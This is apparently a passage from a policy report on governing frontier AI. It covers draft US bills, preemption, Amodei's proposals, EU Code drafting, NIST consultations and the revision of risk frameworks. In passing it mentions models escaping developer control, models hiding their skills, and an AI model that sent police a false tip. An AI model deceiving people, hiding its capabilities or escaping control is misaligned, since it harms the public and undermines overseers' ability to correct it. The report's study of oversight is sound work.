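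These layers resemble the lines of defence inside a well-run company, and SaferAI's scores suggest that most developers had not promised all of them before. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. One signatory could therefore commission a deep investigation and another a brief questionnaire, and both would have met their commitments. A company can also leave the Accord. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the Accord but argued that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

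### Stopping a model with the wrong law

The US government has already forced a company to suspend access to frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release.

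Both restrictions ended within weeks through informal negotiation. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare such measures to the hasty patches that programmers add to bad code. They favour a new expert agency with rules for safety testing and transparency, and cite legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation by the president less accountable and less stable than a statute. The June suspension supports their view. It was fast, which is valuable in an emergency, but a developer couldn't look up in advance which risk would lead to a suspension or what evidence would end one. A future government could use the same power against a company it dislikes, or spare one it favours.

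### The draft bills

Several bills would strengthen the power to stop an AI system, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the main ones. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require audits and create a senior Commerce Department post to license the auditors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop guidelines for tracking and controlling agents.

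In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

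A judge would protect developers against arbitrary orders like the one Anthropic received in June. But the word "imminent" restricts both this draft and the FRONTIER Act. Heron's residual risk of 1.5% a year was over its limit, yet few judges would call an attack with that probability imminent. By the time an attack is imminent, thousands of people may already have the model. This kind of power suits emergencies, but a government that wanted to enforce a risk tolerance would need one that applies earlier.

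Anthropic said it would revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, had called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA).

### Should federal law override state law?

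Much of the anger was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The administration already wanted preemption. Its December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" federal regime in place of a patchwork of state laws and directed the Justice Department to challenge those that conflict with that policy.

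Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal statute has to be unifying and preemptive because a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The patchwork does impose a real burden. A developer that discovers an incident on a Monday may owe New York a report by Thursday and California another twelve days after that, and the two states define what to report differently. If thirty states passed such laws, safety staff might spend their time comparing deadlines.

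The opponents worry about what would replace the state laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that preemption should be narrow and that Congress should override state law only with a very strong federal standard. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that the draft was not such a standard. Cimino also promised clearer wording to preserve the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

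The state laws already contain a compromise. California and New York can both accept compliance with a designated federal rule as equivalent to their own transparency requirements, as Mondaq notes. If Congress passed a strong rule, companies could file one report, and the states would keep their powers in case Congress later weakened it. This would avoid duplicate paperwork but wouldn't prevent one state from adopting a much stricter limit than the others, which is probably what some supporters of preemption fear most.

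Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but a bill still needs the president's signature. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* predicts that the threat of a veto will favour light regulation. States may well enact new laws before the federal government does.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei set out what he thinks legislation should contain. He had already called for binding rules in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he took aviation as his model then, with technical inspections before a model ships. The November proposal goes further into the company:

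- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block their release, internal use or training.
- Evaluators with access like that of employees would work inside each company.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve future models for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
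- A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and block models that exceed them without matching safeguards.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the evaluators to bank examiners and notes that the proposal comes close to requiring a licence to train. The agency could stop a model even if no disaster was imminent, a power missing from Anthropic's October draft. Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on computing power because a developer can earn permission by making its model safer. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

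On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for limits on capability, to be raised only as safeguards are shown to work. According to Parekh, they described no role for government and no enforcement. Of the two companies, therefore, only Anthropic has asked for someone who could overrule it.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects several objections. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short because AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models one by one can't work while nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They say companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval." Bullock likes the essay but not Anthropic's record, and points out that the October draft is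 the only federal bill the company has promoted. As a test, he suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say whether it supports it.

Critics on the right suspect that Amodei's proposed rules are meant to benefit Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that they would burden the company's rivals and give power to evaluators with close ties to it. Rules can be good even if they benefit a company they regulate, and Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic too. But few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some depend on the same developers and funders, so the government has good reason to employ its own examiners.

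### China and the international commitments

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, now in version 3.0, is guidance from a national standards committee, so a company doesn't break the law by departing from it. The 2025 version proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The framework also warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, as Hot Air notes, so Chinese officials share at least one of Amodei's main worries. They don't share his politics, and a foreign ministry spokesman answered his call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

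China's binding rules focus on services offered to the public. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules don't apply to research that a company keeps in-house, where some of the risks of AGI would first appear.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This is frontier developers' clearest joint statement of a duty to stop, but no one can enforce it and each company sets its own thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but the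 next summit, in Paris in 2025, produced none.

The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to manage the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

Many governments couldn't yet enforce a shared limit if they had one. The World Internet Conference examined the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Without such reports, a country would find it hard to notice that a developer had exceeded a limit.

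### Should regulators set the tolerance?

The argument for having policymakers set the limit on a danger is that people shouldn't set it themselves when they profit from the danger and others bear it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this argument to Amodei, who himself writes that commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. Karpf agrees and adds that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

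Liability could in principle correct the incentive by making the company pay for the harm, but it can't do so for the worst cases. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 billion. It would have too little reason to be careful even if courts worked perfectly. Amodei and thezvi both conclude that liability is necessary but not enough.

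One objection is that regulators lack the expertise. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. But choosing a risk tolerance and measuring against it require different knowledge. Whether a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million attack is acceptable isn't a technical question, and AI engineers have no special authority to answer it. Estimating whether Heron stays under 1% is technical, and there the lack of expertise is a serious problem. A regulator that relied on the developer's estimate would give much of the decision back to the developer, who can meet almost any limit with an optimistic risk model.

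Licensed evaluators and government examiners would help, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has. A regulator could avoid giving the stamp of approval that Westover and Sheffield fear only by refusing permission when there is no credible upper bound on the risk. This would sometimes block a safe model.

Another objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, and California and New York chose 10^26. According to a complaint in Hot Air, today's frontier models use about 10^27, a hundred times the EU figure. The complaint is also that Anthropic used the older number in sample legislation. If the estimate is right, the EU threshold, which was meant for frontier models, would now cover models trained with 1% of their computation.

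Training computation is only a proxy for danger, and a threshold based on it becomes outdated in a way that a limit on harm doesn't. Legislators could therefore set the tolerable level of harm in the statute, perhaps as two figures like those the UK's nuclear inspectors use, and let an agency revise the capability thresholds and required safeguards as models change.

Competition between countries is the hardest objection to answer. A government that sets a strict limit may lose its developers to a laxer country, or see a rival build AGI first and less carefully. It can partly address this by law, applying its limit to every model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based. That doesn't cover a model built and used abroad, or one whose weights anyone can download. Hot Air reports that Chinese laboratories released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026.

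Amodei says the US has time to spare. According to Mathur, he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months and wants Congress to protect it by passing three bills that would restrict China's access to advanced chips. But the lead is small enough that a company training two frontier models a year would use up about six months of it in the first year if each 90-day wait delayed its progress by the full 90 days. The actual delay would be shorter because other work would continue. Still, a country can't keep giving up part of its lead for many years unless its rivals slow down too, so a strict national limit eventually needs an international one.

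This is a reason to start with a limit that other countries might adopt, but not to leave the limit to companies, which compete at least as fiercely as countries do and can't sign treaties. Before anyone agrees on a number, regulators could require each developer to state its tolerance as a probability of a described harm. The European Commission is well placed to do this, because the Code's signatories already have to justify their acceptance criteria. If one developer then accepted a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack and another accepted 10%, the Commission would have to explain why it allowed both.

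## Including academics, civil society and the public

A regulator that asks developers to defend their risk tolerance needs some basis for judging the answer, and most of the people affected by the result work for neither the regulator nor the developers. They are stakeholders, a term that covers anyone who can affect an AI system or be affected by it or by a decision about it. ISO 31000 calls for consultation with stakeholders throughout the risk management cycle. Consultation is one of the less studied parts of the cycle for frontier AI, and Ziosi and colleagues left communication and consultation out of their 2026 review to keep its scope manageable.

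### From informing to a veto

Suppose Heron's developer wants to include hospitals whose computers criminals might attack with the model. It could do so to four different degrees.

| Degree | What the developer does | Who decides on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Tells the hospitals what Heron can do and when it will come out | The developer |
| Consulting | Asks the hospitals what protection they need, and considers the answers | The developer |
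| Sharing the decision | Gives the hospitals votes on the release committee | The committee |
| Veto | Promises not to release Heron unless the hospitals agree | Either side can stop it |

Even informing people isn't routine yet. The Mitiga executive who criticised the October incident practices in TechRadar writes that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days.

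The guide for design teams in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses a different scale. It distinguishes consultation, which resembles ordinary user research, from inclusion, where all stakeholders influence the product, and from collaboration, where they help to shape its scope and purpose through long-term partnerships. This scale reflects when stakeholders are involved as well as how much power they have. Hospitals with a veto over Heron's release can block it, but by then it is too late to ask for a model that repairs flaws and is poor at exploiting them. Hospitals that the developer merely consults before training might achieve more.

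### The claim of people who bear the risk

One argument for inclusion is about fairness:

1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people owes them a say in whether it is acceptable.
2. Companies that build AGI impose a serious risk on people outside the company.
3. These companies therefore owe those people a say.

If AGI could escape human control, the second premise holds for nearly everyone alive, so it is hard to know what the first requires. If having a say meant individual consent, one person among 8 billion could stop AGI by refusing. Societies don't usually apply that rule to other risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking each of them, but the pedestrians can vote for the legislature that sets the speed limit. The first premise is more plausible if it means that people are entitled to a fair procedure.

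Existing procedures give a say to only some of the people at risk. A voter in Kenya has no influence over the US Congress, and children can't vote anywhere. The argument also applies to people who would benefit from AGI. If AGI could speed up the search for a cure, delay is a risk to patients who need that cure, so fairness doesn't automatically mean letting the most cautious group decide. But it does count against leaving the choice to developers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calls who sets the levels an important political question and notes that, without regulation, the companies decide.

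### Hazards that developers miss

The other argument is practical:

1. Developers miss some hazards, because they don't know every place where people will use a system, or because they have reasons not to look.
2. Some outsiders know about these hazards.
3. Developers are more likely to learn of them in time if outsiders have a way to tell them.
4. Including outsiders therefore makes it more likely that developers find hazards before anyone gets hurt.

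The October practices, for example, omit identity records. A developer investigating its own agent may not think of a hospital's login records, but they are one of the first things the hospital's security staff would check.

Secrecy weakens the second premise. Hospital staff know their systems, but they don't know what an unreleased model can do. Outside experts can't check much either when a developer redacts the key evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's assessment of its research. The argument works well for hazards in hospitals and labour markets, but badly for hazards inside the model, such as an ability to hide its skills, unless some outsiders get access.

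The two arguments also support including different people. A patient has a claim to a say even if she knows nothing about computers, and a security researcher may find a flaw in Heron even if no attack would ever affect him. Inviting only specialists addresses the practical argument but not the fairness argument, while an opinion poll addresses only fairness.

### What academics contribute

Academics develop methods, test systems independently and bring scattered evidence together. For example, *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises a submission to NIST in which Princeton researchers proposed ways to evaluate the reliability of AI agents. The researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, meaning between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000. Both developers and their critics can test agents against such a figure.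 University laboratories can also publish unwelcome results because they don't risk losing customers by doing so.

Limited access to models constrains this work. A researcher who tests Heron through its public interface can see how often it refuses dangerous requests, but not what the model could do if the refusals failed. The developer can also close her account. Auditors may get deeper access under contract, but most academics have no such contract.

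Money is another constraint. Large experiments on frontier models need a lot of computing power, and a researcher who gets it free from a developer, or hopes to work there, may hesitate to criticise that developer. Public funding for computing would reduce this dependence, and disclosing such ties would at least let readers take them into account.

The field is also small. Stephen Casper and Malcolm Murray both contributed to *Risk Tiers* and to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Casper co-wrote the review by Ziosi and colleagues. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, though the overlap isn't improper.

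### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* synthesises the evidence on advanced AI. World leaders commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and is ultimately responsible for the text.

Bengio and colleagues report that a team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition and that outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate.

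The experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, so governments and companies could comment but had no veto. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the report doesn't recommend specific policies. This protects the science from bargaining between governments. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. That procedure is slower and lets governments soften the wording, but it makes the findings harder for them to disown later.

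The reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 organisations listed as civil society. Many of these organisations are research institutes, and one, NASSCOM, represents India's technology companies. The countries listed for the advisory panel include China, India, Kenya and Rwanda, but not the United States. The acknowledgements list the reviewers but not what each asked for, so readers can't trace how a comment affected the text.

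After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They had good reasons, since the evidence on frontier risks is especially uncertain and a new UN scientific panel can cover the wider risks. But someone who lost a job to a biased hiring system might have chosen differently. Experts can judge how well the evidence supports a claim about a risk, but their expertise doesn't settle which risks the report should cover.

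### Two consultations of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a spring 2023 survey that asked experts which safety practices companies trying to build AGI should adopt. The researchers invited 92 people and 51 answered, of whom 25 worked at AGI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society.

A majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices in the survey. Average agreement was 85.2%, and it reached 98% for risk assessments before deployment and outside audits of models. The researchers suspect that abstract wording contributed to this consensus. Two people can both support outside audits but disagree about who should pay the auditors and what they may publish. The typical respondent spent 11 minutes on the survey, which is hardly enough time to work out a policy.

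On a scale from −2 to 2, company employees gave the practices a higher average rating (1.54) than academics did (1.16). Support for notifying affected parties before deploying a powerful system averaged 0.9, one of the lowest scores. It was 1.3 among civil society respondents and 0.8 among the other two groups, but with so few respondents this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers concede that the sample probably favoured experts they already knew, and suggest that later surveys include people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

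The results were not binding, and companies were slow to act on some of them. In 2023, the respondents supported having a chief risk officer and an internal audit team, which none of the companies appeared to have at the time. Both were still missing from most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025.

The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, consulted more widely. It first put 22 questions about AGI to 55 experts, then used their answers to design a second round that also included lawyers, diplomats, politicians and ethicists. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in during the last weeks of 2023, and about 230 answered at least one question. Participants could read each other's comments and revise their own answers until the deadline.

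Respondents agreed most about an off switch. When rating possible features of a UN agency for AGI, 70% gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability, both human and automatic, to turn off an AGI that violates its operating rules. They were much less sure about institutions. When asked how effective five models of global governance would be, between 41% and 51% answered "high" or "very high" for each. Two nearly opposite models got similar shares, with 47% for a UN agency at the centre of the system and 45% for a decentralised AGI that nobody owns.

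The project recruited participants through its own network, so these percentages can't represent world opinion. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. No government had promised to act on the answers, which the project planned to use next to write scenarios.

### The drafting of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI had a much more direct effect, because it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the law. In July 2024 the EU's AI Office invited organisations to help draft it. They had until 25 August to sign up, less than four weeks in the middle of the summer holidays. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September, including AI developers, other companies, academics and civil society groups.

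Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. Participants joined four working groups and commented on successive drafts, and developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops. The third draft was published on 11 March 2025, and written comments were due by 30 March. A charity with one policy officer has to miss some meetings, while a large company can assign a lawyer to each working group.

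In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, the investigation found that civil society groups using an online platform could often respond to others' contributions only with emojis. The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies that the Commission had hired to support the drafting (Euronews, 2025).

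Some of the imbalance came from the law itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives model developers a leading role in drawing up the Code and other stakeholders a supporting one. This is partly defensible, because developers know best which measures are technically feasible. But developers also had a kind of leverage that charities lacked. In Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could therefore ask for changes in return for its signature.

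The dispute over discrimination helps show who had influence over the Code. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, objected that the third draft listed discrimination and privacy only as optional risks. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that this rested on too narrow a reading of the Act. Members of the European Parliament made a related complaint in a letter, calling the narrowing of the Act's rules a "dangerous, undemocratic move" (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)). The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks, which do not include discrimination or privacy.

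IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely still considered the Code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought its drafters had deferred too much to companies. Complaints from both sides don't show that the Code is about right, because a company can complain about a text it has already weakened. To judge who had influence, people would need to compare the drafts with the requests behind each change.

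The process for writing the AI Act's technical standards is even less open. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the bodies that write them as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has opened an inquiry after a civil society organisation complained that these bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

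### NIST's consultations

In the United States, NIST has consulted on AI agents this year mainly by inviting written comments and holding a workshop. In March 2026, organisations filed more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure AI agents. Most of the organisations listed by Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, are companies and trade associations. Only a few are universities, and none is a trade union or patients' group.

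Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Anthropic and Microsoft also told NIST that the usual definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In October, NIST and two other agencies published a separate definition of a control incident. This was essentially what the two companies had asked for, though their comments may not have been the reason.

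Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that industry has captured this process, because the companies work on many different parts of the technology and no single firm's preferences would prevail. They worry more about the effects of NIST choosing a design. If it adopted one company's method of giving agents a digital identity, for example, every rival would have to build around it. Their first point is more reassuring about competition between firms than about safety, because companies that disagree about digital identity can still agree that rules should be voluntary. The trade associations among the commenters did ask for voluntary guidance.

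The workshop, on 14 May 2026, dealt with AI incidents and drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society. The slides for NIST's *AI Incident Management* show that NIST came with two pieces of work in mind, one on cyberattacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. It still plans to do both. After the workshop, NIST added work on logging, sharing evidence and tracing what agents do, and it plans a permanent forum to continue the discussion, MeriTalk reports.

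So the discussion seems to have widened NIST's agenda, but not to cover everything participants wanted. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also recommended contracts requiring AI suppliers to notify customers of incidents and give them audit rights, but its account of NIST's six planned areas of work doesn't mention contracts.

A smaller group had another chance to comment before the October practices came out. Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. MeriTalk describes the task group as being for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Its membership may help explain why the practices give so little advice to outsiders whose systems an agent breaks into. NIST could test this by asking a few of those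 outsiders to review the next version.

### Asking the public

None of these consultations asked ordinary people what level of risk they would accept. Caputo and colleagues write that society has yet to work out how that level should be decided. They suggest starting with two methods from other risky industries, surveys of affected populations and estimates of revealed preference.

Revealed preference means inferring what risks people accept from how they behave. Suppose workers take a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death if it pays $1,000 more a year. For every 10,000 of them, the employer pays an extra $10 million a year and one more worker dies on average, so the workers behave as if they valued a statistical life at $10 million. The method is of limited use for AGI because people can't opt out of a global risk the way a worker can turn down a dangerous job. The price people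 put on small individual risks also doesn't show what they would accept for human extinction.

Surveys can directly measure which risks the public would accept. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the result will be within about three percentage points of the whole population's answer 95% of the time. The wording of the question matters more than this margin. A 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack is the same risk as a 9.6% chance over ten years, yet some people might accept the first and reject the second. Many respondents will also be thinking about the question for the first time.

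A citizens' panel gives members of the public time to think about an issue. The organisers choose people by lot, pay them, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and ask for a recommendation after several weekends of discussion. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens in this way before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The assembly made recommendations, parliament decided to hold the referendum, and voters made the final decision.

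For Heron, a panel could consider whether better protection for everyone else's software justifies the developer's risk tolerance, and leave the measurements to engineers and auditors. If 100 panel members are chosen purely by lot, there is a 13% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 2% of the population (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), so organisers usually reserve places for different groups. Organisers also need to share control over the choice of experts, because whoever chooses them can steer the result.

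A panel's members aren't accountable to voters, so its recommendation should go to a legislature, which can accept it or explain why it won't. A national panel also can't speak for other countries, but if panels in several countries answered the same question, governments could see where a common limit might be possible.

### Making consultation count

Participants in a consultation often suspect that the organisers have already decided. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* warns against tokenism and "participation-washing", where a company uses the appearance of participation to look responsible. The simplest remedy is to publish each main proposal, the decision on it and the reason. Suppose the hospitals ask for 30 days' notice of Heron's release, and the developer refuses because notice would also help attackers prepare. If the hospitals know the reason, they can propose confidential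 notice rather than just repeat their request.

Someone also has to be able to review the reasons. In 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission how it would reason when deciding whether to approve the Code. Approval would give the Code general validity across the EU. She also asked the Commission to clarify its position that it has no power to assess individual elements of the Code. If that position is correct, participants can't expect the Commission to separately consider objections that the drafters rejected.

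Wealthy firms dominate partly because other groups have less time and money. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* advises developers to pay outside stakeholders for their time with the design team. Payment would help a charity with one policy officer hire a second, but a group that depends on a developer's money may become less critical of it. A common fund distributed by an independent body would avoid this, as it would for auditors. Organisers can also reserve places for smaller groups and hold as many meetings with them as with developers.

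For confidential evidence, the hospitals could instead elect two representatives, who would pass a background check and read Heron's safety case on the developer's premises. The representatives could publish their opinion on whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, without describing any weakness an attacker could use. Having to trust them is a real drawback for the other hospitals, but they would still be better placed than if nobody on their side had read the evidence. The developer must not be able to choose the representatives or block their opinion.

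Consultation also takes time. The EU Code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, and a frontier model can become outdated while its critics are still discussing it. To limit the delay, developers and regulators can consult before training begins on matters that change slowly, such as the risk tolerance and the rules for notifying people. Developers have to make urgent decisions without waiting for a panel. If testers discover a dangerous flaw in Heron after its release, the developer should restrict the model first and consult the hospitals before restoring access.

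## Revising the framework without weakening it

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and Anthropic notes that each new ability had brought new risks. A policy that hadn't changed since 2023 would not have covered many of them. But if a developer can rewrite its framework at any time, the framework doesn't really bind it, because the developer will most want to change a rule when following it becomes a burden. A framework therefore needs rules for how it can be revised.

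### Scheduled, triggered and emergency changes

A scheduled review happens on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Once a year, for example, Heron's developer could check whether its risk models still match how criminals work. This catches slow changes that no single event would reveal, such as a small monthly rise in the number of attackers.

Other reviews follow an event, such as a new capability, an incident or a failed test. If Heron gains a new tool, the developer shouldn't wait for the annual review. The developer should write down beforehand which events require a review, because after an event, somebody can always argue that it was minor.

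An emergency change has to happen within hours. If a trick that defeats Heron's filter appears online on a Friday evening, the engineer on duty should be able to switch off the affected feature without calling the board. One person can safely have this power if they can use it only to add restrictions. The change should then go through the ordinary review procedure within, say, two weeks, and the restriction should stay in force until that review is complete.

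### Different speeds for different parts

| Part of the framework | When it should change | Who approves the change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Continually | The risk owner |
| Tests and key risk indicators | With each new model, or when a test becomes too easy | The chief risk officer |
| Safeguards and their required strength | When the model, its tools or its attackers change | The risk owner, after a challenge from the risk officer |
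| Capability thresholds | About once a year, or after an event that shows they are wrong | The board |
| Risk tolerance | Rarely | The board and, ideally, a public authority |

The upper rows mostly record facts about AI, which change quickly. The tolerance is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and a better model doesn't change that. Heron's developer could reduce its residual risk from 1.5% a year to the 1% tolerance by extending its identity checks, which would make power companies safer. It could also raise the tolerance to 2%, which would be much quicker but wouldn't reduce the risk.

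The tolerance should also be open to revision, because a citizens' panel might reject the figure or researchers might find that the attacks do more damage than assumed. But the developer shouldn't raise the tolerance in the same month as a release that depends on it.

### Planned adaptation and the legal deadlines

Researchers who study regulation use the term planned adaptation for rules designed from the start to be revised. The regulator commits to re-examining the rule and arranges to gather the evidence it will need. In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The limits change with the medical evidence, but the aim is always to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The agency has often missed the deadline and outside groups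 have sued to force a review, so a review date is worth more when someone outside the organisation can enforce it.

Five years between reviews is far too long for frontier AI, and gathering evidence can also be slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with dangerous biology. The company found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A developer can reduce this problem by starting studies for the next review as soon as the current review ends, and by designing them so that testers can quickly repeat the most informative parts on a newer model.

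The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why, and signatories must give the AI Office the new version within five business days. California's SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

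These deadlines keep a framework up to date, but they do less to keep it from getting weaker. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework without approval from anyone in California and publish the justification a month later, when Heron could already be on sale.

The deadlines also apply to the document a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be the one that guides its most important decisions. Anthropic published a separate document for the new legal requirements, and OpenAI did the same in May 2026. According to OpenAI's document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company will continue to develop its Preparedness Framework alongside it, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. So a company could probably weaken its voluntary framework without being legally required to justify the change, as long as its compliance document stayed accurate.

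### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history of any developer's framework. Anthropic issued four versions in the first 20 months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks. The table also draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on the company's duties |
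|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Links capability levels to safeguards, with a pause if the safeguards aren't ready | New |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubles the interval between full assessments to six months; replaces fixed tests with a broader argument; adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
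| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
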